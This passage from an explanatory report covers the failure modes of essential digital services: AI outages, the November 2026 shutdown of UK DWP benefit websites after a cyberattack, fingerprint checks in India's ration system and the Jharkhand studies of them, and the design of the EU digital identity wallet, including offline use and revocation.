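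| Power | One switch cut off De Novo's batteries and generators | A building with its own supply, batteries and switch |
| Supplier | The Daejeon fire stopped hundreds of government systems, and Memphis may have stopped both Grok and Claude | Another company, which does not rent from the first |
| Staff and their tools | OpenAI's automated system reinstalled the faulty configuration on 25 July | A separate team, or a rule against changing both routes on the same day |

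The last row is the easiest for companies to forget. OpenAI's faults of June and July, De Novo's power cut and the Daejeon fire all began while people or automated systems were maintaining or changing equipment. Maintenance is still necessary, because neglected equipment also fails. But the people who maintain the main route often have access to its backup as well, so one mistaken command can reach both. Finishing work on one and watching it for a day before touching the other leaves a working route if they have made a mistake.

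A backup that is completely independent of the main service is expensive and rarely possible. A clerk at a counter can serve someone whose phone is dead, but not if the clerk's screen depends on the same registry that the app could not reach. For the shortest failures, keeping a recent copy of the records may be enough. A pharmacy with yesterday's list of prescriptions can refill most of them today, and a printed identity document needs no server. Copies go out of date, so they are a poor basis for opening a new account or paying out a large sum.

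The fallback must also be ready before the failure. Someone who switched from Claude to another assistant on 3 September would have needed an account there and would have had to authorise the new agent to make payments. Under AP2, Google's payment protocol, the old agent's mandates would not have moved with the customer. Ticong advises companies to rehearse by removing their main AI model from a task and checking that employees can finish it without asking for new access. A household can run a similar test by switching off the phone that holds the agent for an evening and trying to pay a bill without it.

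## The shutdown of British benefits websites in November 2026

The AI outages of July and September were accidents, but in November 2026 the British government shut down essential services deliberately. Late on Thursday 26 November, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays the state pension and many other benefits, detected an attempt to break into its systems and took most of its public websites offline. DWP (2026) announced the shutdown the next morning and promised that regular benefit and pension payments would go out as normal.

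Claimants used the department's websites directly, without an AI agent in between. The attackers may have used AI, though the websites were closed to claimants either way. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs on 30 November that the attack was "AI-enabled", but according to ThreatRoundup's *UK Prime Minister Says the DWP Hack Was AI-Enabled* (2026), Downing Street said only that its speed and nature suggested AI tools.

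### What went offline and what came back

Universal Credit is a monthly payment for people who are out of work or on low pay. Claimants use an online journal to report changes and exchange messages with staff. The shutdown cut all 8.4 million claimants off from their journals, according to Inquisitr's *DWP confirms cyber attack as Universal Credit portal stays down* (2026).

*If you've been affected by the DWP cyber attack*, from the charity Citizens Advice, lists the other benefits affected: the State Pension, Pension Credit, Personal Independence Payment (PIP, for disabled people of working age), Disability Living Allowance, Attendance Allowance, Carer's Allowance, and the "new style" versions of Jobseeker's Allowance and Employment and Support Allowance. The shutdown also stopped Tell Us Once, which lets a bereaved family report a death to several public bodies at once.

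The timeline below draws on Semblen's *UK DWP cyber-attack*, a digest that cites the outlet that reported each event. It also draws on ministers' written answers in UK Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) and two other entries with the same title.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 November | DWP detects the intrusion attempt late in the evening |
| 27 November | DWP announces the shutdown, and its staff regain their internal systems |
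| 28 November | DWP confirms a deliberate attack |
| 30 November | DWP puts 600 extra staff on its phone lines |
| 2 December | Universal Credit returns online, while pensions and PIP stay offline |
| 3 December | A minister says DWP has made no estimate of the cost |
| 7 December | A minister confirms that self-employed claimants can report their earnings online again |

The Universal Credit website was offline for six days. Carter (2026) reported in *Universal Credit Website Back Online* that after it returned, DWP still could not check new claimants' identity documents online, so staff did this by phone or at a jobcentre. Carter also noted that DWP had given no date for a full return to normal.

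### Why the payments continued

DWP makes about 2.5 million regular payments a day. At that rate it would have sent about 10 million on the four working days from 27 November to 2 December. Once DWP has approved a claim, it sends each payment to the claimant's bank account without requiring a login, so a closed website does not interrupt payments. Indian ration shops, by contrast, check a customer's fingerprint before handing over food.

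Pat McFadden, the minister in charge, explained that DWP clears payments several days in advance, so Friday's money was already on its way when the attack came to light. Staff regained access to their internal systems by the end of Friday. If they had been locked out for longer than those few days, the payments might have stopped too.

This separation made it much easier for DWP to keep the websites closed. Some of the affected systems held personal data, so *L*, the loss if an intruder got in, was large. *H*, the harm of shutting out rightful users, was fairly small at first because the money kept arriving. DWP could fail secure at the login and fail operational on payments. McFadden could promise that nothing would return until it was safe. Had every payment needed a login, each day the websites stayed closed would have left about 2.5 million payments unpaid, and ministers would have faced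 great pressure to reopen early.

But *H* rose as the days went by, because payments depend on information that goes out of date. Self-employed people on Universal Credit must report their earnings every month, normally online. Lilian Greenwood, answering for DWP in the UK Parliament, said the department asked them to bring their figures to a jobcentre or had a case manager ring them. If reporting dates fall evenly through the month, about a fifth of these claimants were due to report during the six days offline, and all of them would have been due during a month offline.

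If benefit payments continue while the websites are down, so do payments that should have stopped. A widow who could not use Tell Us Once had no quick way to report her husband's death to the state, so his pension might have kept arriving until she could. She could then have expected a request to repay it.

Claimants also need a working bank account to receive the money. Semblen records that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, suggested people consider opening a second bank account to "add a bit of resilience". A second account is reasonable protection against trouble at a bank, but DWP pays the benefit only into the account it has on file. Bot Mutiny's *DWP Cyber-Attack Enabled by AI, PM Burnham Says* (2026) reports that claimants could not make updates online during the shutdown, so anyone who needed to switch accounts that week had to get through by phone.

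### Whether anyone missed a payment

Some claimants reported late payments, but McFadden told the House of Commons on 30 November that the delays were unrelated to the attack. His argument about advance clearing is convincing for money due on 27 November, but weaker for payments due several days later, because staff had to clear those during the disruption. DWP insiders told The Guardian that tens of thousands of manual payments due early the following week could pile up, and that staff would have to work through them over the weekend.

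DWP's assurances covered "regular" payments, which may not include the manual payments. An MP asked how many payments of each type DWP had missed each day. Stephen Timms answered for the department on 7 December but gave no number. He repeated that regular payments were unaffected and told anyone with a problem to ring the helpline (UK Parliament).

Without a count of late payments, nobody outside DWP can tell whether the attack delayed anyone's money. A backlog of 25,000 would be 1 per cent of a normal day's payments, so DWP could truthfully say the system was working while 25,000 people waited for money they needed.

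### What claimants had to do and write down

DWP told claimants that it would not sanction them (cut their benefit as a penalty) for missing appointments or failing to report changes because of the attack. Sanctions it had already processed still applied. According to the subheading of *Universal Credit is back online, but the DWP warns of more disruption* (Peters, 2026), the department also promised that nobody would lose money because of what they could not do while the site was down.

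Citizens Advice explained what people should do in the meantime.

| Task | Route during the shutdown | What the claimant should record |
|---|---|---|
| Claim Universal Credit or most other benefits | Keep trying online, then ask for the claim to be backdated | Each day they tried |
| Claim PIP, Disability Living Allowance or Attendance Allowance | Phone, because these cannot be backdated | If nobody answers, the time of the call and the length of the wait |
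| Report a change of circumstances | Phone, and try again the next day if nobody answers | What they said, to whom and when |
| Report a death through Tell Us Once | Keep trying online | Nothing specific, but a family whose reference number has expired needs a new one from the registrar |

The rules on backdating determine whether a delayed claimant loses money permanently or only receives it late. Someone who first tried to claim Universal Credit on 27 November can ask for it from that day, but the first payment may still be delayed. If it arrives in January, they will not have had that money for food in December.

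People who delay claiming any of the three disability benefits cannot recover the money for the days they missed. For example, someone who would qualify for a hypothetical £100 a week loses about £86 if they wait six days for the website to return. They could have claimed by phone on the first day if they had known to, but DWP's first notice told people to try again later if a service was unavailable. DWP can keep its promise that nobody loses money only if every disabled claimant heard about the phone option and got through, and some of them will find a long phone call harder than a form.

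The 600 extra staff may not have been enough if many people rang at once. An adviser who spends 15 minutes on each call can take about 30 calls in a working day, so the extra staff could take 18,000 a day. If one in a hundred Universal Credit claimants rang, that would be 84,000 calls, or almost five days' work for the extra staff. Citizens Advice presumably had such queues in mind when it told people to write down how long they waited.

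The outages also disrupted jobcentres. Sarah Merritt, a 23-year-old graduate, told The Guardian that she had walked to a jobcentre before her appointment was cancelled because of the outages. Officials could not use their internal systems until Friday, so the same failure affected both the counter and the website, although the counter reopened much sooner.

Phoning claimants while a website is down can also help fraudsters. DWP warned people that it never asks for personal or financial information by text or email. But its case managers were phoning self-employed people that week to ask about their income and expenses, and a criminal could make the same kind of call. The safe response is to hang up and ring the published helpline, which lengthens its queue.

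### Who should have to prove a failed attempt

Claimants who want backdating have to ask for it and may have to show when they first tried to claim. People who are ill, in crisis or unaware that a daily note of failed logins could help them get backdated payments are the least likely to keep one. DWP knew when its websites were closed, so it could instead have treated every claim made in the first week after reopening as if it had arrived on 27 November.

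The main objection is that some people would receive money for days before they had thought of claiming. The cost would be limited, though, because DWP would still check whether each person qualified on those days, and nobody could gain more than about 12 days, the time from 27 November to the end of that first week. If 20,000 people each gained three extra days at £15 a day, the bill would be £900,000. These numbers are also invented, but DWP could replace them with real ones and compare the total with the cost of staff reading thousands of handwritten notes.

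A cheaper compromise would be a simple page, hosted away from the affected systems, that takes a name and a date and sends back a receipt. Claimants would have proof without writing anything down. But the page would collect personal details during a cyberattack, and fraudsters would copy it within hours. Automatic backdating avoids these risks because it needs no new data.

DWP would need the power to backdate claims for PIP and the other two disability benefits when a declared shutdown delays them. This would help the people who lose most under the present rules. If it requires a change in the law, Parliament would need to make that change before the next attack.

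### How an agent that files claims would have fared

An AI agent asked to apply for Universal Credit on the evening of 27 November would have seen the same error message as everyone else. With the website switched off, the agent could not have submitted a claim there, so its usefulness to the claimant would have depended on what it did next.

An agent is well suited to the record-keeping that Citizens Advice recommends. It can try the website once a day without forgetting, save a screenshot with the time and draft the request for backdating. Nobody has established whether DWP would accept such a log as proof. The log should also go to the claimant by email or on paper, because anyone who later lost their account with the agent would otherwise lose the evidence too.

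Agents that retry too often would do harm. A million agents each trying once a day would send DWP's website about 12 attempts a second, but if they tried every minute it would receive almost 17,000 a second, which could look like an attack and might delay the reopening. OpenAI's outage of 23 July lasted longer because a supplier's automatic defences started dropping traffic. Agents that can make phone calls should also limit their attempts, since thousands of them redialling would push people who ring for themselves further back in the queue.

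The agent would also have to handle Universal Credit and PIP differently. For Universal Credit, it could try again the next day, but for PIP it needed to tell the user immediately to phone. Retrying later for both would have cost a disabled user money, and the user might not have noticed, having handed over the job to stop thinking about it. An agent must therefore never report a claim as filed until it has confirmation from DWP, and it should tell the user about a failure the same day.

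Claimants have to complete some steps themselves. Even after 2 December, new claimants had to prove their identity to a member of staff by phone or at a jobcentre. Self-employed claimants had to report their income and expenses to a case manager, who might ring without warning. Someone whose agent does their bookkeeping might not have been able to answer, particularly if the agent was also unavailable. A one-page monthly summary, printed or saved on the phone, would be enough.

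## Fingerprint checks for food rations in India

British claimants were still paid in November because DWP sends payments without requiring a login. India's Public Distribution System, which involves no AI agent, usually asks people to prove their identity each time they collect food. The system provides free grain to about 800 million people under the National Food Security Act of 2013. Most people receive 5 kilograms each per month, while the poorest households receive 35 kilograms regardless of size. Each household collects its grain from a licensed shopkeeper, called a dealer, using a ration card that lists all its members.

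In 2016 and 2017, Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India, began requiring fingerprint checks for most ration cardholders. Economists studied the change as it happened, so the harm to rightful users who were refused is better measured than in most lockouts.

### What happens at the counter

Aadhaar is a 12-digit number that the Unique Identification Authority of India issues to residents, along with a record of their fingerprints, irises and face. The ration dealer enters the ration card number in a small machine and selects the household member at the counter, who presses a finger on the reader. The machine sends the print and that person's Aadhaar number to the Authority's central database. *An Architecture for Distributed Digital Identities in the Physical World* (2025) explains that every request must include the number because the database does not search for people by fingerprint.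 It compares the print only with the record for that number, so if a clerk typed the wrong number beside someone's name, the check will fail even if the fingerprint is perfect.

Nazar Khalid pointed out on the RICE Institute's blog that the machine, the fingerprint reader, the internet connection and the remote servers must all work at the same time. If each failed independently on 5 per cent of visits, all four would work on about 81 per cent.

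| Cause of failure | Does coming back another day help? |
|---|---|
| Fingers worn by age or manual work | Rarely |
| No signal | Often |
| Dead machine or server fault | Often, at the cost of another trip |
| Aadhaar number missing or wrong in the ration records | No, until an official corrects the record |
| The only linked member is ill or away | Only once that person can travel to the shop |

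The Wire's *In Jharkhand’s Kunti, Mandatory Aadhaar for Pension Has Excluded the Most Vulnerable* reports that the Authority told the Supreme Court in 2018 that as many as 12 per cent of authentications for government services failed. These failures are not random. A labourer whose fingerprints have worn away will probably fail again next month, so a modest average can hide a small group who almost never get through. If the failures were random, fewer than two customers in a thousand would fail three times in a row.

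### The experiment in Jharkhand

Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, studied 132 blocks, the administrative units below a district, with about 15 million beneficiaries. To allow a fair comparison, the state introduced the fingerprint check early in 87 randomly chosen blocks and left the other 45 without it until May 2017. The researchers surveyed households in early 2017 and measured leakage, the gap between the grain the state sent to shops and the grain that reached cardholders.

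Jharkhand's ration shops were extremely corrupt in the 2000s, with leakage of 80 to 85 per cent. Drèze, Khera and Somanchi noted from the experiment's data that by early 2017 leakage had fallen to about 20 per cent in the blocks without fingerprint checks, and that at most 3 per cent of cards were fake. Computerised records and better public knowledge of entitlements had already brought about much of the decline.

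Requiring a fingerprint did not reduce leakage. The average household received about as much as before but spent slightly more time and money collecting it. Households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their card lost benefits. Their loss was 10 per cent, according to the study's 2020 working paper. These households tended to be poorer, less educated and of lower caste.

The lack of any gain makes sense given how dealers steal. Many hand over 18 kilograms and record 20, a cut known as *katauti*. A fingerprint proves that the customer came to the shop, but not how much grain she received.

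The state also cancelled cards that had no linked number, calling them fakes. The Wire, citing the study, reported that about 88 per cent of the deleted cards belonged to genuine households. Officials gave totals for 2017 that ranged from 300,000 to 1.16 million cancelled cards. That would mean between 264,000 and about a million genuine households lost their cards, though this is a rough estimate because the percentage comes from a sample. Nobody told the cardholders about the cancellations or gave them a reason. One cancelled card belonged to the family of Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old girl who died in September 2017 after prolonged hunger. State officials attributed her death to malaria.

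### Reconciliation, and the dispute about it

In July 2017 Jharkhand began to use the fingerprint records to decide how much grain each shop should get, a reform called reconciliation. Until then a dealer received enough grain for every card registered at the shop. If a cardholder did not collect her 20 kilograms, the dealer could sell them. Under reconciliation, the state subtracts those 20 kilograms from the next delivery.

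The state applied the rule to past months as well. According to its records, the average dealer in the 87 blocks held more than 7,700 kilograms of undistributed grain, about a month's supply, but many dealers had already sold some or all of it. Deliveries to those blocks fell about 38 per cent short. For every 100 kilograms the state withheld over four months, cardholders received 49 kilograms less, so almost half of the cut fell on them even though dealers had diverted the grain. In July alone, another 1.6 million people, 13 per cent of beneficiaries, got no food from the system. The state suspended reconciliation within four months and did not bring it back until August 2018, after the study had ended.

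| Reform | Evidence | Effect on leakage | Effect on cardholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint check | Random assignment of blocks | No fall | 10 per cent less for households without a linked number |
| Cancelling unlinked cards | Survey of a sample of deleted cards | Little to gain, since few cards were fake | About 88 per cent of deletions hit genuine households |
| Reconciliation | Comparison of the months before and after | A fall that largely faded within three months | 1.6 million more people without food in the first month |

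Muralidharan and colleagues conclude that corruption fell, but that between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point during the reforms. Drèze and colleagues objected to this summary, arguing that the state recovered grain that dealers had already taken, which it could do only once, and that the finding did not come from the randomised part of the study. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar replied, defending their method and interpretation.

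The two groups mostly agree about what happened in 2017 but disagree about what a better version of reconciliation would have done. In the 45 blocks that started later, dealers had only two months of missing stock to account for, and the disruption was milder. Muralidharan and colleagues infer that reconciliation might reduce leakage without hurting cardholders if it started with no backlog. Drèze and colleagues call this extrapolation speculative. Neither group has data from after August 2018, which might have settled the question. The finding that fingerprint checks alone did not reduce theft is much firmer, because it rests on random assignment.

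### What the household survey adds

Drèze, Khalid, Khera and Somanchi had already reached the same conclusion by another method. In June 2017 they surveyed 890 randomly selected households in 32 villages across eight districts, and summarised the result as "pain without gain". Khera told The Wire that most households reported receiving the same amount in May 2017 as in the month before the check began. The survey was much smaller than the experiment and had no randomised comparison group, but its findings on leakage match the experiment's. It also found that the check excluded widows, elderly people and manual workers most.

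An earlier analysis by Drèze suggests greater losses. Scroll reported that cardholders in Ranchi district received only 49 per cent of their entitlement after the check became compulsory. That figure came from government data, which may have missed grain that dealers handed over without using the machine, so the true loss may have been smaller.

### The case for checking

India's government had good reason to distrust its beneficiary lists. The estimated share of benefits going to ineligible people rose from 29 per cent in 2004–05 to 37 per cent in 2011–12, according to PRS Legislative Research. In July 2026, a parliamentary committee reported that states had removed 68 million ration cards between 2013 and 2025, and credited the removals with improving the targeting of the subsidy. The committee also listed 3.4 million dead beneficiaries and 3 million duplicates still to be checked (PRS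 Legislative Research, *Standing Committee Report Summary*, 2026).

A fingerprint check can catch someone using a dead person's ration card, but not someone whose income is too high to qualify. In July 2026 Delhi cancelled 179,825 cards, four-fifths of them because officials found from tax data that the family's income was too high (The Pioneer's *Delhi govt cancels 1.79 lakh ration cards for violating eligibility criteria* (2026)). These cancellations may well have been correct, and they did not require fingerprint readers in shops.

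The best argument for checking fingerprints at the counter is that cardholders can now collect their grain anywhere in India. A bricklayer from Jharkhand can collect his in Mumbai, where the dealer has never seen him and needs some proof of who he is. His dealer at home knows his face, so a state could require a fingerprint away from home and accept the card alone at the customer's usual shop.

*Alternatives to Aadhaar-based Biometrics in the Public Distribution System* (2019) goes further, arguing that most of the benefit comes from checking biometrics once, at registration. Drèze and colleagues prefer smart cards, which can record each sale without a fingerprint. A neighbour could take the card to the shop for someone who is ill. But a dishonest dealer could keep customers' cards, so smart cards would need inspections too.

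### Why dealers turned people away despite the fallbacks

India officially allows three alternatives when a fingerprint check fails, though the details differ between states. The customer can receive a one-time code on the phone linked to their Aadhaar number and read it to the dealer. The dealer can use a manual override, which records the sale against the ration card without a matching print. If the machine cannot do that, the dealer can write the sale and the reason in an exception register, usually a notebook. In late October 2017, weeks after Santoshi Kumari's death, the central food ministry instructed states to serve people whose authentication failed and to record these cases separately.

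The instruction did not reach every family. Governance Now's *Aadhaar disruption claims another life* reports the Right to Food Campaign's account of Usha Devi, who lived in Jharkhand with her husband, children and mother-in-law, Etwariya Devi. In October 2017, a dealer's machine failed to match Usha Devi's fingerprint. The family received none of its monthly 25-kilogram ration from October to December, and Etwariya Devi then died. These facts cannot establish that hunger alone killed her, but the family went without rations for two months after the ministry's instruction.

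In Outlook India's *Government Deleted 2.49 Crore Ration Cards In Five Years* (2025), Satish Dhebe, a ration dealer near Pune, said that one-time codes can fail because many families share one mobile phone, and the person who has it may not be at home or in the shop when the code arrives. He also described elderly customers whose thumbprints never match. He said dealers could not hand out grain without electronic re-verification. A rule allowing exceptions does not help customers whose dealer believes this.

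The dealer decides whether to use the override and bears the risk of using it. Drèze and colleagues describe a widow who lives alone and whose fingerprint does not work. Before reconciliation, a dealer would give her rice anyway because he lost nothing by it. Afterwards, the state deducts any grain that the machine has not recorded as sold, so he would be paying for her food. Dhebe earns between 1 and 1.5 rupees a kilogram, paid six months late. If he served the widow 20 kilograms, he would earn at most 30 rupees and could lose 20 kilograms of rice. If he refuses, he loses only the commission, and nobody questions him.

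If dealers can override the fingerprint check whenever they choose, they can invent failures and sell the grain. An official who sees 100 exceptions from one shop cannot tell from the register whether elderly customers' fingerprints failed to scan or the dealer made up the failures. If officials look only for theft, they will blame the dealer with the most exceptions, so the safest choice for every dealer is to grant none, even when a customer's fingerprint does fail.

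### What a failed fingerprint says about the customer

By a rough estimate, about four in five refusals are mistakes, even if the machine catches every fake card. If 1,000 people come to a shop with a card, 30 of the cards are fake, using the upper estimate from Jharkhand. If 12 per cent of the other 970 people also fail the check, the machine refuses 146 people in total, of whom 116 are genuine.

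Refusing a customer is better than serving them only when the chance that they are an impostor exceeds *H* / (*H* + *L*), the threshold from earlier cases. Here *L* is the loss of a month's grain to someone with no right to it, and *H* is the harm to a poor family that goes without the same grain. *H* is surely at least as large as *L*, so the threshold is at least 50 per cent. The chance of an impostor is about 20 per cent, so the dealer should serve the customer. The check fails secure, although failing operational would lose at most one household's ration for one month.

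The calculation covers only the customer. A dealer could still cheat, but inspectors can check for that after people have eaten. If half the entries in an exception register are false, an inspector who visits ten randomly chosen households from it has a 99.9 per cent chance of finding at least one false entry. If one entry in ten is false, the chance is 65 per cent, and a few months of visits would still expose the dealer.

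### What the Supreme Court held

In September 2018, in *Puttaswamy v. Union of India*, India's Supreme Court upheld, by four votes to one, the law that lets the government require Aadhaar for subsidies, so a state may still ask for a fingerprint before it hands over rice. The majority recorded the Attorney General's assurance that no deserving person would be denied a benefit because authentication failed, and wrote that the regulations should provide other ways of proving identity. Justice Chandrachud dissented and would have struck the law down, partly because he believed a person's right to food should not depend on the odds of a fingerprint match.

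The majority's position gives a refused customer a good argument but little she can use at the counter, because it sets no deadline for the dealer and names no official who must serve her that day. She would have to know about a judgment written in English in Delhi and quote it to a dealer who loses grain if he agrees with her.

### Re-verification and the frozen cards of 2026

The government now also checks identity away from the counter. An amendment in force since 22 July 2025 requires every household to complete an electronic identity check, known as e-KYC ("know your customer"), every five years, according to SCC Online (2025). States must also temporarily disable cards that nobody has used for six months and then check the households in the field.

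At the shop, one member's fingerprint is enough for the whole household, but e-KYC requires everyone listed on the card to pass, as Free Press Journal's *Ration Card Holders Must Complete eKYC* explains. A failure can lead to cancellation. If each person had a 5 per cent chance of failing, a family of five would almost always have someone who could pass at the shop, but all five would pass e-KYC only 77 per cent of the time. Small children and grandparents, whose prints are the hardest to read, cannot rely on another member's fingerprint for e-KYC.

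People can now also complete e-KYC through a government smartphone app that scans the face. This helps those with worn fingers, if they own a suitable phone and still have the phone number linked to Aadhaar. Sakina Begum, who sells plastic cutlery from her home in Mumbai, told Outlook India that she had no smartphone. She went to her ration shop three times in 2025, and the server failed each time. She completed e-KYC in July but received no grain afterwards. The dealer told her that her card had been cancelled and that he did not know why.

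The government announced in September 2026 that it would disable 15.8 million "inactive" ration cards from October, and gave holders three months to reactivate them through e-KYC (Hindustan Times' *Centre to disable 15.8 million ‘inactive’ ration cards from October* (2026)). That is nearly 8 per cent of the 205.8 million active cards reported in Kashmir Life's *Jammu Kashmir Has 16.58 Lakh Active Ration Cards* (2026). The Kerala newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) describes this as a first phase. About 1.8 million people in Kerala do not collect their rations in a typical month (Kerala Kaumudi's *17.85 lakh ration cardholders in Kerala may stop receiving food grains* (2026)). The state had asked for more time by 23 October (Hindustan Times' *Keralam seeks extension of deadline for ration card e-KYC* (2026)).

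Some of these cards belong to people who have died, moved abroad or no longer need free rice, and freezing those does no harm. But a woman whose fingerprint has failed at the shop for six months also has no recorded purchases, so she counts as inactive under the rule. To get her card back she must pass e-KYC, and if she has no smartphone, she has to try the same finger again. Field verification could get her card restored if an official visits before the three months end and has the authority to restore it without a fingerprint.

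The government does not need to remove anyone to make room for others, at least nationally. The parliamentary committee found that the law's ceiling of 813.5 million people left room for about 7.9 million more. A state could therefore keep a doubtful card working until someone visits the household.

### Counting the people who leave without food

In December 2024 an MP asked how many ration cards each state had cancelled since e-KYC began, and why. The minister replied that the department held no data on cancellations caused by e-KYC and that states had been advised to check each case (Ministry of Consumer Affairs, Food and Public Distribution, *Cancellation of Ration Cards Due to E-KYC*, 2024). A year later the same minister told parliament that states had cancelled 24.9 million cards since 2020 and that the central government had received no complaints of wrongful deletion, Outlook India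 reported. The Mumbai Rationing Kruti Samiti, a local forum, receives hundreds of requests for help every month from people with e-KYC problems, deleted cards or missing rations. These requests evidently do not reach the ministry as complaints of wrongful deletion.

Khera explained in *Aadhaar Failures* (2019) that the scale of the problem was hard to know because the government released so little data. Sameet Panda, a right-to-food campaigner, wants the government to publish a list of cancelled ration cards with the reasons and let people contest the cancellations. A list with names would expose poor families to fraudsters, so the state could instead publish totals by shop and reason and send each household its own notice.

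The figures that the government does publish can improve when people lose their food. The committee reported that 99.8 per cent of cards had a linked Aadhaar number. If 90 of 100 cards have one, an official can reach 100 per cent by linking the other ten or by deleting them. According to The Wire, officials in Jharkhand admitted in 2017 that they commonly cancelled unlinked job cards, which give access to a separate public employment programme, to meet the target of 100 per cent.

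A useful count would start with everyone who came to the shop and left without grain. The machine can record each failed attempt with its cause and print a slip for the customer. When the machine isn't working, the slip has to be handwritten. After a second failure, the customer should be entitled to buy grain with her ration card, and the state should credit the dealer with that grain as if her fingerprint had matched. The dealer would then have no financial reason to refuse her. Officials could compare shops with similar customers and question a dealer who reports no sales without a fingerprint match among hundreds of elderly people as closely as one who reports too many.

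## The European digital identity wallet and the right to use another way

Indian ration dealers may serve a customer whose fingerprint fails, but they risk losing grain if they do. EU law gives more explicit protection to people who cannot or will not use a digital credential. Regulation 2024/1183 requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet and forbids penalising people who go without one.

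The wallet is a phone app that stores official documents, such as an identity card, driving licence, disability certificate or diploma, and lets people show them to whoever needs proof. The wallet does not involve an AI agent, but an agent that applies for a benefit or opens a bank account for someone must first prove who that person is, and in Europe the wallet may become the usual way to do it.

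### Which countries have one

The regulation gave member states 24 months from the date its detailed technical rules took effect. The first of these rules took effect on 24 December 2024, so the deadline is 24 December 2026. Gatis Ozols, a senior digital official in Latvia, said in early December that practically no country would meet it, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026).

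In September, Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) counted three countries that had delivered a wallet. On 26 October, *Where each country in Europe stands on EUDI Wallet adoption* (2026), a tracker run by the wallet company iGrant.io, also listed three of the 27 member states with a wallet in public use, along with six testing with the public and 18 in closed trials.

| Country | Position in late 2026 |
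|---|---|
| Italy | IT-Wallet is in use, with EU approval pending |
| France | France Identité is in use, with EU approval pending |
| Denmark | AltID is in use but lacks some of the required functions |
| Germany | The d-you wallet is due on 2 January 2027 |
| Czechia | Launch expected in early 2027 |
| Latvia | Launch expected in the first half of 2027 |
| Estonia | The state invited bids in May 2026 and expected to take about a year to sign a contract |

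The lists differ on some countries. Euronews' *EU Digital Identity Wallet* (2026) named Finland as a leader alongside Italy and France, but the tracker lists Finland as being in a closed trial. Liang's *Europe's digital ID wallets move from pilots to public rollout* (2026) reported in September that Romania had launched an app called ROWallet, but the tracker still counted it among the closed trials in October. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a launch, because people can install an app months before it has EU approval.

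Approval is delaying the wallet in many countries. Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets* quotes a draft in which ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, warned that no security standard for the wallet would be ready by the end of 2026. Ozols also blamed unfinished certification rules. A 2026 assessment published by the Council of the EU nevertheless rated the wallet as the only one of 42 digital policy areas with "significant progress". The assessment measured development, which every member state has begun, rather than whether residents can use the wallet.

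Public services that require an electronic login must accept the wallets from the end of 2026. Some private companies, in fields such as banking, telecommunications, healthcare and energy, must do so a year later, according to *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)* by RIA, Estonia's state information technology authority.

### Who issues a credential and where the key sits

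Four kinds of organisation take part. A wallet provider supplies the app, and may be the state itself, a company working for it, or an independent company that the state recognises. An identity issuer puts the owner's name, date of birth and other core details into the wallet. Other issuers, such as universities and licensing offices, add their own documents. An organisation that asks for proof, such as a bank, is a "relying party" in the regulation.

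The wallet relies on a pair of linked numbers called a private key and a public key. The private key produces digital signatures, and anyone can use the public key to check them but not to forge them.

1. The wallet's secure hardware creates a new pair of keys. The wallet provider signs a statement that the hardware is genuine, and the wallet passes it to the identity issuer.
2. The issuer checks who the person is, then signs a record that contains both the identity details and the public key.
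3. When a bank later asks for proof, it sends the wallet a fresh random number. The owner unlocks the wallet and approves the request, and the private key signs the number.
4. The bank checks the issuer's signature on the record and the wallet's signature on the number.

A thief who copies the record cannot use the copy, because signing the next random number requires the private key. The key must therefore never leave its hardware. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2979* (2024) requires wallets to protect such keys in a "tamper-resistant device".

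That device can be a security chip in the handset, a SIM or a remote server. Germany's design uses a remote component that the owner unlocks with a separate PIN, according to BMI's *Wallet Revocation*, a page of the wallet's official design documents.

### Showing the wallet without a connection

Wallets must work offline "where appropriate". The regulation defines offline use as an in-person interaction in which the wallet does not need to reach any remote system. The owner typically shows a QR code or taps the phone on a reader, and the two devices connect directly over a short-range link such as Bluetooth. The reader requests only the data it needs, so a bar can check whether a customer is over 18 without learning her name. The reader verifies the signatures using a stored copy of the issuers' public keys.

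This protects against several of the outages described earlier. During the De Novo power failure that stopped Diia, people with a wallet that stored its key on their phone could still have proved their identity face to face until the battery ran out.

If a wallet's signing key is kept on a server, the wallet can use it only when the phone can reach that server. Such a wallet would need a connection even at a counter, or a second key in the handset for documents that people often show offline. The advantage is that phones without a suitable security chip can still run the wallet. A government that chooses this design should tell users which documents will not work offline.

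### Checking that nobody has cancelled it

A signature proves that an issuer once approved a document, but not that the approval still stands. If a bar checked each customer's document with the issuer, the issuer would learn which bars its citizens visit. The Commission's rules require wallet providers to publish the validity status of cancelled wallets in a way that preserves privacy.

One way to show whether a digital document has been cancelled is to publish a list with one digit for each document, 0 if it is valid and 1 if it is cancelled. A list covering a million documents takes up about 125 kilobytes, so a bar can download all of it and look up one entry privately. Another method is to issue documents that expire within a day, so nobody has to cancel them. *Comparison of Credential Status Mechanisms for the Digital Wallet Ecosystem*, by Germenia, Manfredi and colleagues, compares older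 and newer methods.

An offline reader can only use its latest copy of the list. If a bar downloads the list every night, it will still accept a wallet cancelled at noon until the next download. Refusing every wallet whenever the list is a few hours old would shut out far more rightful owners than thieves, so the old copy is good enough for an age check. A bank should check the wallet's current status before opening a credit line.

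### A phone stolen in Lisbon

Suppose a German tourist uses the d-you wallet in 2027 and a thief steals her phone in Lisbon on a Saturday evening. To use the wallet, the thief would need to unlock the phone and know the wallet's PIN, so BMI does not treat the loss of the phone alone as a security problem. She should still cancel the wallet in case the thief watched her enter the PIN.

She cannot cancel the wallet from the wallet itself. The Commission's rules therefore require wallet providers to offer a login "independent of wallet units", through which an owner can ask for cancellation, and the regulation makes cancellation free. But the rules do not require this login to work without her phone number. If the provider texts her a code, it goes to the stolen SIM. A paper code at home in Leipzig will not help until she gets back. She needs a login method that she can use from a hotel computer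 and has set up before the trip.

Cancellation then passes through several hands. *Revocation Chaining*, an article from iGrant.io, explains why no single organisation can do it alone:

- The wallet provider can cancel the wallet but cannot see or cancel the identity record inside it.
- The identity issuer can cancel the record but does not know that anyone has stolen the phone.
- The bank or bar sees the record but is not allowed to see the wallet's own status.

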